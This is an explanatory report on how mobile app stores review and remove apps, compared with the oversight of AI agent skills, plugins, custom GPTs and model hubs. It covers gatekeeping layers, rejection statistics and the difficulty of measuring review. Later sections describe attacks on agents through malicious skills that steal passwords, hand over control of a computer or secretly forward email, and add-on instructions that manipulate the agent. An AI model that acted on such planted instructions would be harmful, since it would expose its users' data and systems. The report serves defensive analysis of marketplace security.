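# What mobile app stores teach about overseeing applications built on AI models

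## Who controls what in mobile app stores and in AI ecosystems

A mobile app store is an online catalogue from which people install programs on their phones. Apple opened its App Store in 2008, and Google opened its store for Android phones, now called Google Play, the same year. Outside developers write nearly all the apps in both. Apple and Google decide which apps to list, what those apps may do on a phone, and when to remove them. This makes them gatekeepers, meaning companies that decide which third-party software reaches users through their store, system or model.

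AI companies have moved into a similar position. A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on which other people build products. The model provider is the company that develops the model and offers access to it. The products built on it are called downstream applications, such as a tutoring chatbot or a tool that sorts invoices. Many are now agents, AI systems that take actions in other software on a user's behalf, for example by sending an email as well as drafting it. Someone has to keep harmful applications away from people, but who should do this is much less obvious than it is on a phone.

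### One app, from submission to removal

On an iPhone, Apple controls three layers. The operating system, iOS, runs every other program and grants access to storage, the network and the camera. The store lists the apps. The developer account ties each app to whoever submitted it. According to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, the company had 60,597,750 registered developers and 2,172,472 apps, so the great majority of accounts have no app in the store. Google controls the same three layers on Android, though Android has long made sideloading (installing an app from outside the official store) easier than iOS has.

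To publish an app that photographs receipts and adds them up, a developer registers an account, accepts Apple's contract and uploads the finished program. Apple reviews the app before anyone can download it, and in 2025 it rejected a little under a quarter of the submissions it reviewed. If the app passes, it gets a page in the store, where users can install it. The phone installs the app inside a sandbox, an enforced boundary that keeps a program from accessing the files, memory and functions of other programs. When the app first needs the camera, iOS prompts the user to grant a permission, which lets a program use a protected resource.

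A month later the developer fixes a bug and submits a new version. Most phones will install it automatically, because that is the default. Apple counted 46.6 billion automatic updates and 702 million manual ones in an average week of 2025, so users chose fewer than 2% of updates themselves.

If the receipt app turns out to be a fraud, Apple can take down the listing, as it did with 166,899 apps in 2025, and close the developer's account. It can also withdraw an app from a single country. In early 2025, a federal law kept 39 apps by ByteDance, TikTok's owner, out of the American store, while people elsewhere could still get them. A takedown doesn't necessarily affect copies already on people's phones. Stopping those requires a separate power, remote disabling.

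Because one company controls all three layers, it can use one to limit the harm from a mistake at another. For example, an app that deceives its reviewer still runs in a sandbox, which restricts what the app can access.

### Five places to act in AI

In AI the layers mostly belong to different companies, and no single one of them covers every product.

The model provider's paid interface is the most familiar point of control. A developer who wants a model in a product usually pays to use one through an API (application programming interface). The product sends text to the provider's computers, and the model produces a reply. Since every request passes through the provider's machines, the provider can inspect it, refuse it, or cut off the customer who sent it. The provider can't see the rest of the product. If a tutoring site sends in a pupil's essay, the provider has the essay and the model's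 comments on it, but not whatever else the site keeps about that pupil.

The agent platform is the program inside which a model acts, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or the open-source OpenClaw. It turns the model's output into operations like opening a file or running a command, so its maker has roughly the position that Apple has with iOS. Makers use that position very differently. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same add-on runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API but with the user's full privileges in Claude Code, which has since gained optional isolation modes. Agent platforms have also reached the general public. Meta launched a personal agent, Muse, in September (Meta, *Introducing Muse*, 2026). Much as app stores take a cut of sales, Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale (Osmonbekov,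 *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026).

ChatGPT comes closest to the iPhone arrangement. OpenAI lets people make custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions, reference files, selected tools and links to outside services. OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store* announced the opening of a store for them in January 2024. Custom GPTs run only inside ChatGPT, so OpenAI controls the model, the platform and the store. But according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, the company does not audit or control how outside services use the data a GPT sends them. OpenAI is now retiring custom GPTs in favour of plugins, which package instructions, files and connected apps together. The standard retirement date for Enterprise customers is December 11, 2026.

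Other marketplaces distribute agent add-ons, which are installable extensions that give an agent new instructions or tools. An add-on may be a skill, which is a folder of written instructions, or a tool server, which is a program offering the agent a fixed set of operations with defined inputs. ClawHub is the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills. Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory* offers a single command that installs a skill into Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and many other agents, none of which Vercel makes. This arrangement differs most from phone app stores, because Vercel can decline to list a skill but has no operating system with which to confine it after installation.

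Model-hosting sites, of which Hugging Face is the largest, let users upload and download whole models. Many are fine-tuned, meaning that someone has trained a foundation model further for a particular purpose. The site can delete a model's page, but anyone who has already downloaded the model can still run it.

Many AI products are still phone apps, so Apple and Google can examine and remove them. But the model usually sits on a server that neither company runs, and the developer can rewrite the model's instructions there without submitting anything for review.

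### What a skill is made of

People find and install skills much as they do apps, but skills contain very different things. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December, and several dozen agent products have since adopted it. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder with one required file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a header that gives the skill's name (at most 64 characters) and describes what the skill does and when to use it (at most 1,024 characters). The instructions follow, in ordinary language and with no restrictions on form. The folder may also hold scripts that the agent can run, reference documents, and assets such as templates.

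Li and colleagues give a skill for PDF files as an example. Its description mentions extracting text and tables. Its instructions tell the agent to run a bundled script on the file, to call a second script if the user wants to merge several files, and to download the PDF first if it is online.

An agent loads all this in stages:

1. At startup the platform puts the name and description of every installed skill into the text that the model works from, at a cost of about 100 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one).
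2. When a request comes in, the model compares it with those descriptions. If one fits, the agent reads the full instructions, which the standard recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens.
3. The agent opens other files only if the task needs them. Anthropic describes a skill whose form-filling instructions sit in a separate file, which Claude reads only when there is a form to fill in.

A person opens an app by tapping it, whereas a skill can start because a model matched the request to a sentence that the skill's author wrote. When the agent runs a skill's script, the model receives the output but not the code, so it can act on the result of a program it has not read.

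Li and colleagues distinguish all the actions open to the agent (*A*), such as file operations, network calls and starting other programs, from the actions that the skill declares (*D*). Someone who installs the skill has at best looked at *D*, but approves all of *A*, in every later session. The skill's header has an optional field for listing the tools the skill may use, but the standard does not require platforms to enforce it. Claude Code applies the field when it authorizes tools, while Anthropic's toolkit for building agents does not read it.

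The folder also doesn't always contain everything the skill uses. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, analyzed 1.43 million skills and found that 22% relied on external services, 15% on separate software packages and 9% on other skills. A reviewer who reads only the folder will miss anything these dependencies add.

### How many of each

A figure like "millions of AI applications" combines things that have little in common. Skills alone have at least three plausible totals. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted the listings on ClawHub. *@skills* (2026) crawled public code repositories for skill folders, and Jia and colleagues used a far larger collection of publicly available skills. For hosted models, theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026) gives a count, and for consumer agents, CNA's *Meta puts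 Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) gives the number of accounts for one product.

| What | Count | Date | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apps in Apple's App Store | 2,172,472 | 2025 | Apple |
| Custom GPTs ever created | over 3 million | January 2024 | OpenAI |
| Skills listed on ClawHub | 68,096 | July 14, 2026 | Xiong and Zhang |
| Skill folders in 1,133 code repositories | 56,804 | July 2026 | *@skills* |
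| Publicly available skills analyzed | 1.43 million | mid-2026 | Jia and colleagues |
| Public model repositories on Hugging Face | 2.96 million | August 2026 | theCUBE Research |
| Muse accounts in the US and Canada | over 10 million | October 2026 | CNA |

The App Store figure is the cleanest of these, since every app in it went through Apple. The custom GPT figure is old and includes GPTs that their makers never shared. Collections of skills may include many near-duplicates, since Jia and colleagues found that 59% of skills shared a name with another skill. Model counts have the same problem. Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's count of more than 300,000 models derived from its Qwen family, while The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the site's own study, gives 151,448 on Hugging Face. The Muse figure counts people with accounts rather than software, and having an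 account doesn't mean using Muse. Around the start of October, The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* put the number of people who gave Muse at least one prompt a week at just over 3 million.

For a gatekeeper with a limited number of reviewers, the spread of downloads probably matters more than the total. On Hugging Face, 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, so checking some 44,000 of them would cover nearly everything that people fetch. ClawHub is less convenient. Its listings nearly doubled between March 20 and June 22, 2026, from 33,399 to 65,175, and Xiong and Zhang found that the most popular tenth took only 47% of downloads. Checking those 6,500 skills would leave more than half of the downloads unexamined. (Downloads are a rough guide to danger in any case. An attacker who wants one company's passwords needs only one installation.)

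### Four kinds of harm

"Harmful software" also covers several different problems, and a control that works on one may be useless against another.

Some developers write software to attack the people who install it, such as the password-stealing skills found on ClawHub in February 2026. Other software does the job it advertises but also takes more data than it needs, like a flashlight app that copies the address book. The developer of such an app may have broken no law, and the user may never find out.

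A third group of apps harms people other than the user. Nudify apps, for example, use AI to make fake nude images of real people from ordinary photographs. The customer gets what they paid for and has no reason to complain, and the person in the photograph never installed anything. A scan for malicious code would find nothing, because the code does what its makers intended.

Finally, software does damage by mistake. Every program has bugs, but an agent decides its own steps and can carry them out in someone's real mailbox, so more can go wrong and the damage can be worse.

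*If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties* (Bouzoukas, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a finance team whose agent sorts emailed invoices. Someone installs an add-on that is supposed to reconcile the invoices automatically. It asks for broad access to email and files, which seems reasonable for the job. A week later, a supplier calls to say that a confidential attachment has gone out. The add-on may be malicious or just badly made, and the team has no record that would show which. Bouzoukas thinks a marketplace should be able to establish from its own records what ran, what access it had, what it changed and when it stopped.

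A marketplace that only distributes folders would struggle to do that. It has the add-on's files and perhaps its publisher's name. The agent platform is better placed to log the commands, and the model provider processed the text of the emails but may not know that an add-on was involved. If the marketplace deletes the listing, the finance team's copy keeps working. So for any control, on a phone or in an AI system, we need to ask what the gatekeeper must be able to see and what it must be able to stop.

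## Pre-publication review on mobile app stores

Pre-publication review means that people, automated tools or both check software before users can get it. Apple reviews every app and every update, and Google reviews apps before they appear on Google Play. Both companies report rejecting large numbers of submissions, but there is much less evidence about the ones they approve.

### Apple's process

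A developer submits an app through App Store Connect, Apple's website for managing apps. The submission includes the finished program, a description, screenshots, a link to a privacy policy and notes for the reviewer. If the app has accounts, the developer must also supply a working login or a demonstration mode with stand-in data. For the receipt app described earlier, that would mean an account containing sample receipts. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* group the rules under five headings (Safety, Performance, Business, Design and Legal) and cover matters as different as pornography, crashes and payment methods.

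Software does part of the review. Apple scans every app for malware. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) describes other tools that compare an app with existing ones, look for patterns typical of malicious software and flag suspicious changes in updates, so that reviewers know where to concentrate. An automated check can also send a submission back before anyone has looked at it. One developer reported on Apple's *App Review* forum that this happened to their first app because of a problem with a licence link.

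A reviewer then uses the app. In Apple's *Tips for preventing common review issues*, an undated talk, Greg Bradley of the review team describes colleagues on three continents who together speak more than 80 languages. They try apps on physical devices instead of simulators, both with and without an account. Bradley says they use an app as a customer would, not necessarily as a quality-assurance team would. A reviewer who uses the receipt app this way will probably notice a crash at login, but is much less likely to discover that the app will start copying photographs to an unknown server a week after installation.

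Reviewers also have little time for each app. Cult of Mac relayed an older CNBC report that most decisions took five or ten minutes and that each reviewer had a quota of 50 to 100 apps a day.

If the reviewer rejects the app, Apple tells the developer which guideline is at issue, and includes steps to reproduce any bug and logs for any crash. The developer can reply with an explanation, fix the problem and resubmit, or appeal. A new submission may go to the back of the queue, and Apple warns that repeated rejections for the same violation make later reviews slower. If a reviewer finds an unrelated violation in a bug fix for an existing app, Apple can approve the fix anyway and let the developer deal with the violation in the next submission, unless the violation raises a legal or safety concern.

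### Google's process

Google describes its process in less detail. Some checks happen before a developer submits an app. Android Studio, which many developers use to write Android apps, now warns them about policy problems as they type. When they prepare to submit, further checks test for common faults such as a broken privacy-policy link or improper use of a permission.

Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes, and it keeps checking apps after publication. In 2025 it added its latest generative AI models to help human reviewers find malicious patterns faster. Google doesn't explain in its account of the year what counts as a check or how often a human reviewer opens the app, so its review is hard to compare with Apple's.

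### How much of review is quality control

Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025 and rejected 2,093,244 of them, or 23%. It also reports the rejections by section of the guidelines. The percentages below add up to more than 100 because one submission can break several rules.

| Guideline section | Rejected submissions that broke it | Share of all rejections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance | 1,354,418 | 65% |
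| Legal | 495,673 | 24% |
| Design | 415,532 | 20% |
| Business | 283,820 | 14% |
| Safety | 151,159 | 7% |

The Safety section accounts for 7% of rejections, but the rest are not all quality control and business policy, because the headings don't match what most people mean by safety. The Safety section deals largely with offensive content, protection of children and physical harm. Privacy rules come under Legal. The ban on hidden features, which matters a great deal for catching malicious software, comes under Performance, next to the rules about crashes and placeholder text.

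Apple's other figures allow a rough correction. It rejected over 443,000 submissions for privacy violations and over 22,000 for hidden or undocumented features. Adding those to the Safety section gives about 616,000, or 29% of rejections. Apple rejected a further 371,000 for being spam, copying other apps or misleading users. If all of those count as well, the share rises to 47%. Both percentages are probably somewhat high, since a submission may appear in more than one category.

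So at least half of rejections, and possibly well over half, seem to be about something other than protecting users from harm. This fits with Apple's *App Review* page, which says that more than 40% of unresolved issues fall under a single completeness rule that covers crashes, unfinished content and missing information. Users benefit from apps that don't crash, but the figure of two million rejections is a poor guide to how many dangerous apps Apple stopped.

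Apple also reports that it approved 387,087 submissions after an earlier rejection, which equals 18% of rejections. The share of rejected apps that never reached the store could be far smaller than the other 82%, because developers can submit an app many times. An app that fails four times and then passes presumably adds four to the rejections and one to the later approvals.

Apple also rejects new apps much more often than updates. It rejected over 1.2 million submissions of new apps and nearly 800,000 updates. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that about 600,000 new apps came out in 2025. If each of those took one successful submission, Apple received about 1.8 million new-app submissions and rejected about two-thirds of them. That leaves around 7.3 million updates, of which it rejected about 11%. These rates combine two companies' data and could be off by a fair amount, but the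 gap between them is too wide for that to matter much.

These figures exclude TestFlight, Apple's service for testing unfinished apps with volunteers, where Apple also reviews submissions. In 2025 Apple blocked more than 2.5 million TestFlight submissions over fraud or security concerns, more than all its App Store rejections combined. Apple doesn't say how many distinct apps or developers those submissions came from.

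### Why counts of blocked apps can't show effectiveness

Google reported that it stopped 1.75 million policy-violating apps from reaching Google Play in 2025, down about a quarter from 2.36 million in 2024. Google attributes the drop to identity checks on developers, mandatory pre-review checks and testing requirements, which it says discourage people from submitting harmful apps.

That may be right, but the count would also fall if reviewers had become worse at their job. The number of blocked apps is the number of bad apps submitted multiplied by the share that review catches, and Google publishes only the result of that multiplication. Suppose that Google caught 90% of bad apps in 2024. Then developers submitted about 2.62 million and 260,000 got through. Two quite different versions of 2025 fit the new figure:

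- Developers submitted 1.84 million bad apps and Google caught 95% of them. About 90,000 got through.
- Developers submitted 2.62 million again, but Google caught only 67%. About 870,000 got through.

The blocked count is the same in both cases, although users face more than nine times as many bad apps in the second. (The catch rates are invented for the illustration.)

Pre-review checks also make the number of blocked apps harder to interpret. If a developer fixes a broken privacy link after a warning, the app is not counted as blocked, though the same mistake might have added to the count a year earlier. The count can therefore fall even if the number of malicious apps stays the same. Apple's rejection figures have all the same problems, and they count submissions rather than apps, so a developer who keeps resubmitting one bad app can add several rejections.

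### Unwanted apps on 12 million phones

A better test is to trace where the software on people's phones came from. Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2020) did this in *How Did That Get In My Phone*, using records from 12 million Android devices between June and September 2019. The phones ran a security company's antivirus program, which reported each app file it found and, in many cases, which program had installed the file, such as Google Play, another store or a web browser.

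The researchers called a file unwanted if at least four antivirus products flagged it on VirusTotal, a service that runs many such products on the same file. The term covers malware, such as programs that steal banking passwords, and also less serious nuisances, such as apps with abusive advertising. In four months, 18.3% of the phones encountered at least one unwanted app. The researchers had VirusTotal results for only 13% of the files and treated the others as harmless, so they regard the figure as a lower bound.

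They then compared sources by their detection ratio, which is the share of distinct files phones installed from a source that were unwanted. The ratio was 0.6% for Google Play and 3.2% for alternative markets, meaning Android stores other than Google's. On this measure, alternative markets were about five times as risky.

However, the ratio counts a file once whether one person installed it or a million people did. Someone about to install an app would rather know the risk per install, and for that we need the shares of installs:

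| | Google Play | Alternative markets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all installs | 87.2% | 5.7% |
| Share of unwanted installs | 67.5% | 10.4% |
| Detection ratio (different files) | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| Risk per file, with Google Play as 1 | 1 | 5.3 |
| Risk per install, with Google Play as 1 | 1 | 2.4 |

The bottom row is each source's share of unwanted installs divided by its share of all installs. The result is 0.77 for Google Play and 1.82 for alternative markets, so an install from an alternative market was about 2.4 times as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play. The table covers only the quarter of installs for which Kotzias and colleagues could confirm the installing program. When they repeated the analysis on all 1.7 billion installs, with some sources possibly misidentified, the figures were 6.5 times per file and about 3.6 times per install.

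The paper doesn't give an absolute rate per install. If we use Google Play's 6 in 1,000 as its rate per install, then 1,000 installs from alternative markets would include about 14 unwanted ones, not the 32 we would expect from the detection ratio. Out of 1,000 installs from all sources, about eight would be unwanted. Roughly five of those would come from Google Play, one from an alternative market and two from elsewhere, such as software the manufacturer put on the phone. Google Play was much safer per install but still delivered most of the unwanted apps, because people installed so much from it.

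The gap between the two measures suggests that alternative markets carried many bad files that few people installed. Software from manufacturers and phone companies had the opposite pattern. Its detection ratio was only 1.2%. Yet it accounted for 6% of unwanted installs and just 0.4% of all installs, presumably because a few bad files reached many phones. A gatekeeper that wants to reduce harm should care more about installs than about files, and a ratio based on files can mislead it.

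Pre-publication review probably accounts for some of Google Play's lower rate, but the study can't show how much, because the 0.6% also reflects Google's work removing apps after publication, banning developers and scanning phones. If review drives attackers away from Google Play, its users are better off, but this makes the comparison harder to interpret, because some of those attackers will have moved to the alternative markets and raised the rate there.

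The users and the apps differ as well. Some people use alternative markets because Google restricts or doesn't offer its store where they live, and they may want different kinds of apps. The antivirus labels could also bias the comparison. The second most widespread family of "unwanted" software in the study was a tool that disguises an app's code, which both malware developers and honest developers who want to prevent copying use. If honest developers in alternative markets use such tools more often than those in Google's store, the alternative markets will look worse than they are.

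Alternative markets also varied widely around their average detection ratio. Amazon's store had a ratio of 0.7% and the phone maker Vivo's had 0.9%, both close to Google Play's. Huawei's store had 11.7%, and Bazaar, an Iranian store, had 10.5%. Evidently stores other than Google's can keep their rates low, but having a store does little by itself to ensure this.

The data are now seven years old, and Google's newer figures can't replace them. Google says that Play Protect, its built-in scanner for Android, identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play in 2025 and blocked 266 million risky sideloading attempts. These are again counts of what Google caught, with no total number of installs to divide them by and no matching figure for Google Play. Apple's transparency report has no estimate of how many harmful apps are on people's iPhones.

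The 2019 study was possible because an independent record showed where each app on millions of phones came from. Comparing marketplaces for agent add-ons will require a similar record. Without one, people will judge the marketplaces by how many add-ons they say they have blocked.

### Review when submissions double

For most of the App Store's history, review became faster. MacRumors (2016) reported that the average wait had fallen from 8–10 days in May 2015 to about two days a year later. By 2021 Apple was reviewing 73% of apps within 24 hours, according to MacRumors (2021). Runway's *App Store and TestFlight review times* uses data from teams that manage their releases with Runway's software. Between August 2024 and January 2025, their apps waited an average of 7 to 11 hours in the queue and then spent about an hour in review.

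One reason for the improvement may be that developers were submitting fewer new apps. 9to5Mac's *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps* reports that the number fell by 46% between 2016 and 2024. Then AI coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex let people who can't program produce a working app from a written description, a practice called vibe coding. The number of new apps rose 30% in 2025, and in early 2026 it was 84% higher than a year earlier. *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* (Sellers, 2026) gives Sensor Tower's estimate of about 560,000 new apps in the first half of 2026, double the number in the same period of 2025. But downloads grew by just 2%, according to *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026).

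Developers soon complained of delays. The Next Web's *Vibe coding is flooding Apple’s App Store, and Apple is fighting back* described waits of 7 to 30 days or more in March 2026, with most of that time spent in the queue before a reviewer opened the app. Apple denied that reviews were taking longer. It said in April that it was processing over 200,000 submissions a week, 90% of them within 48 hours, with an average of 1.5 days. It added that a person still reviewed every submission, with growing help from AI tools.

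By autumn, the volume had almost doubled again. Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down by a flood* (October 20, 2026) gives Apple's latest figures. Apple processed an average of 378,000 submissions a week over the previous 12 weeks, compared with about 175,000 a week across 2025. It again gave the average review time as 1.5 days, and said minor updates took 14 hours on average. Apple said it was now prioritizing updates to existing apps, using more automation and discouraging developers from resubmitting apps with the same unresolved faults. It acknowledged that some new apps take longer because they need more scrutiny.

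Small and mid-sized game studios, however, told Mobilegamer.biz that some approvals were taking several weeks. One studio had waited more than a week for Apple to approve five apps that Google had approved within 24 hours. On December 5, developers on Apple's forum were still reporting waits of 9 to 20 days, many of them for a first app.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. People whose apps pass in a day don't go to a forum to say so, so the posts don't show how long review typically takes. The average, in turn, doesn't show how long the slowest reviews take. *App Stuck Waiting Review (routine update)* (2026), a forum post from July, quotes a confirmation email in which Apple states that it reviews 50% of apps within 24 hours and over 90% within 48. Suppose that the fastest half take 12 hours on average and the next 40% take 36. For the overall average to reach 1.5 days, the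 slowest tenth must then average about six and a half days. At the October volume, that tenth is nearly 38,000 submissions a week. Apple's numbers are therefore compatible with many developers waiting a week or more. Since updates have priority, most of those waiting are probably trying to publish something new.

Data from Runway are consistent with this. Choicely, a company that sells app-building software, reports that on September 26, 2026, Runway's tracker showed an average of about 7 hours in the queue, no worse than before the surge. Runway's customers are mostly professional teams who submit frequent updates, the group Apple now puts first. However, the time in review had risen from about an hour to 2 hours 21 minutes. Google Play has no equivalent tracker because Google's publishing system doesn't report when an app is in review. The best evidence available is the studios' reports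 that Google is as quick as ever, which don't show whether its reviews are as careful as before.

Waiting time is a poor guide to the quality of review. At the old quota of 50 to 100 apps a day per reviewer, Apple would have needed about 350 to 700 full-time reviewers for the 2025 volume, and would need 750 to 1,500 now. If a person still looks at every submission, Apple has either hired many more reviewers or reduced the time each submission gets. More automation could make up for the reduced time, or it could let more harmful apps through. Apple publishes nothing that would show which has happened. AI marketplaces will face the same problem sooner, because a model can write a skill faster than it can write an app, and a marketplace that promises human review has to pay for the reviewers' time.

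Some critics think Apple misdirects its reviewers' time. Friedman (2026), in *The App Store review process needs fixing*, objects to reviewing every update from developers with long, clean records, and argues that this takes time away from catching scams. Friedman cites a fake version of the password manager LastPass that passed review in 2024, and proposes a programme for trusted developers. The rejection figures give the idea some support, since updates fail far less often than new apps. But a trusted account would become more valuable to steal or buy, and an app can turn harmful after approval, so Apple would still have to check some updates.

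App stores could also charge for review. *The App Store Review Process Needs Fixing* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Phillip Shoemaker, who once ran App Review and says Apple discussed fees more than once in those years. He expects a free first submission, perhaps four free updates a year, and a charge for faster service. Fees would deter people who submit dozens of apps, but they would also give honest developers a reason to delay a security fix until the next free update.

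## Pre-publication review of agent add-ons and custom chatbots

The makers of ChatGPT and Claude have borrowed much of this process for their own marketplaces. A developer submits an add-on, software checks it, a person may look at it, and the developer can appeal a refusal. Other AI marketplaces let anyone publish, or index whatever skills they find in public code repositories. The evidence about what gets through is in some ways better for skills than for phone apps, because skills are public files that researchers can download in bulk.

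### What the marketplaces check

Anthropic lists two kinds of add-on for Claude: plugins and connectors (its term for tool servers). The table compares the published rules for these add-ons with those for ChatGPT plugins and custom GPTs.

| Type of listing | Automated check before listing | Human review before listing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT plugins | Scans of descriptions, skills and tools | A review team decides on the submission |
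| Claude plugins | Validation and a security scan | A reviewer reads versions that the scan holds back |
| Claude connectors, "Community" | Policy scan | None by default |
| Claude connectors, "Verified" | Policy scan | Reviewers test each tool |
| Custom GPTs | Possible but not guaranteed | Promised in 2024, absent from the current publishing rules |

OpenAI asks the most of developers. Its *Upload and submit your plugin* requires anyone whose plugin uses a tool server to supply a demonstration account, a video and eight test cases, five in which the plugin should act and three in which it should not. In the example, a plugin for searching notes should act on a request to find notes about a product launch, but not on a request to transfer $100. Testing when a plugin should not act makes more sense here than on a phone. A note-taking app has no button for sending money, but people can ask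 an agent for anything, and the model has to recognize that the plugin can't help.

A plugin that contains only skills needs no test cases, so reviewers must judge it from its text and the scan results. However, the effects of free-form instructions are the hardest of any add-on's to predict from reading.

Much of OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* would be familiar to an app developer, including the bans on copycats, unfinished demos and misleading descriptions. Other rules exist because a model reads the listing. A developer may not use the description to steer the model away from rival plugins, or hide instructions by encoding them. Each operation must also appear as a separate tool, so that reviewers can see everything the plugin can do. Anthropic has similar rules and also bans add-ons that tell Claude to fetch instructions from elsewhere.

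For Claude plugins, Anthropic scans each version and passes it, refuses it or holds it for a reviewer. By default, a reviewer publishes each version that passes, but Anthropic describes reviewers as reading only the versions that the scan holds. Connectors get less attention. Anthropic scans each new one automatically and lists it with a "Community" label. It may later choose connectors for closer review because they seem highly useful to Claude users, so reviewers spend their time on the most useful connectors, which may not be the most suspicious. A connector that passes this review gets a "Verified" label, though Anthropic warns that verification isn't a security audit.

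The open MCP Registry lists tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting them to agents. According to Anthropic, the registry requires publishers to prove they own the server's web domain, but Anthropic's own directory doesn't. This proof helps establish who runs a server, but not what the server does with the data it receives.

### Custom GPTs that broke the rules

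OpenAI announced a new system of human and automated review when it opened the GPT Store in January 2024. *Sharing and publishing GPTs*, from OpenAI, now states only that a GPT may go through automatic checks before publication. A GPT with an "action", a maker-defined connection to an outside service, must link to a valid privacy policy.

It is easy to check that an action links to a privacy policy, but the policy may be useless. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) examined 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 actions, using a language model to compare the data each action collected with what its privacy policy disclosed. Nearly half the actions collected at least five kinds of data, and a fifth collected more than ten. Only 5.8% clearly disclosed what they collected, and several asked for passwords, which OpenAI prohibits. The language model will have misread some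 policies, but it would have to have misread a large share of them for the true figure to be a majority.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by Shen and colleagues, who examined 755,297 custom GPTs and found that 2,051 of them, or 0.27%, broke policy, with violations that included privacy leaks and harmful content. This result seems much more favourable than the previous one, but the two are compatible, since a store can contain few chatbots built for a forbidden purpose and many that neglect the paperwork. The share of GPTs reported to break policy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule the researchers tested.

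OpenAI could have found some violations by searching its own store, without a better detector. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) reports that a search there for "girlfriend" returned several chatbots with that label, although OpenAI had banned GPTs made for romantic relationships.

### Malware scanning on Anthropic's Enterprise plan

Directory review doesn't cover a skill that an employee downloads elsewhere and uploads to Claude. Anthropic has a separate scanner for these skills, but Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (November 2026) reported that only customers on the Enterprise plan, which has a 20-seat minimum, get it. Companies on the cheaper Team plan can also install add-ons, but Anthropic tells them to use trusted sources and audit anything else themselves.

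Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* describes a scanner available only on Enterprise plans. Claude reads the uploaded skill or plugin, usually within a minute or two, and returns a pass, a warning or a fail. An add-on that gets a warning can still be used, but a fail blocks it unless someone with the right permission overrides the result.

However, Novaknown goes too far in claiming that Anthropic checks add-ons for malware only for Enterprise customers. Plugins in Anthropic's public directory go through a security scan before they are listed, regardless of who installs them. A ten-person company on the Team plan therefore gets a scanned plugin if it uses the directory, but not if someone uploads a folder from ClawHub.

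The Enterprise scanner also has large gaps. It doesn't scan tool servers or skills that an organization had before turning scanning on. It is unavailable to organizations with certain data-protection arrangements, including the configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* adds that skills uploaded through the API are not scanned.

For everything else, Anthropic offers organizations a checklist: read every file, run the scripts in a sandbox, find out where any network requests go, and look for instructions to hide actions from the user. This is good advice for a company with a security team. But Novaknown points out that on the Team plan, administrators can't see the files in skills their colleagues create.

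### The attacks on ClawHub

ClawHub let anyone publish skills at first and added scanning after attackers had exploited this. In February 2026 the security company Koi audited 2,857 ClawHub skills and found 341 malicious ones, according to Novaknown. Most of them installed a program that steals passwords from Macs. Two weeks later Koi's count of malicious skills had reached 824.

Nearly one in eight skills in the first audit was malicious, which is a damning result for open publication. It is harder to tell how much the later scanning helped. The various counts of malicious skills differ by a factor of more than 100 as a share of the skills examined:

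| Source of count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share | What counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Koi, February 2026 | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% | Skills judged malicious in an audit |
| Snyk, another security company | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | Confirmed malicious payloads |
| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | 98,380 in two other registries | 157 | 0.16% | Skills that misbehaved when run and that two reviewers judged malicious |
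| Etteib and colleagues, later in 2026 | about 134,000 in three marketplaces | 131 | 0.10% | Flagged skills that human reviewers confirmed |

The table omits Koi's count of 824 because the original 2,857 skills are the wrong denominator for it. Dividing by that total would give 29%, but ClawHub was growing so fast that it had 33,399 listings by March 20. A higher count, 1,184, is also in circulation. It could be consistent with the other two if it includes everything attackers ever uploaded, but the denominator would then have to include every skill ever published, even those since removed. None of the three counts measures the share of ClawHub that was malicious at a later date.

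Growth alone would have made ClawHub look much safer, though the number of users at risk might not have fallen. If ClawHub had removed no malicious skills and attackers had added none, the original 341 would have made up 1% of the listings in March, down from 12% of Koi's sample.

### The search for malicious skills in 98,380

Liu and colleagues used a stricter definition and collected skills from different marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which index public code repositories without vetting what they list. Many of those skills were probably written for their developers' own use. An attacker who wants victims has more reason to upload to a busy marketplace like ClawHub, so we should expect Liu and colleagues to find a lower rate.

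The researchers first used software to look for 14 patterns associated with attacks, such as code that collects passwords, and a language model to check the instructions for attempts to manipulate the agent. These checks left 4,287 skills. They ran each one in an isolated container that held fake passwords as bait, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers then examined those 762 and judged 157 to be malicious. One was a calculator that gave a stranger control of the user's computer, and another was an email skill that secretly copied every message to an attacker. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

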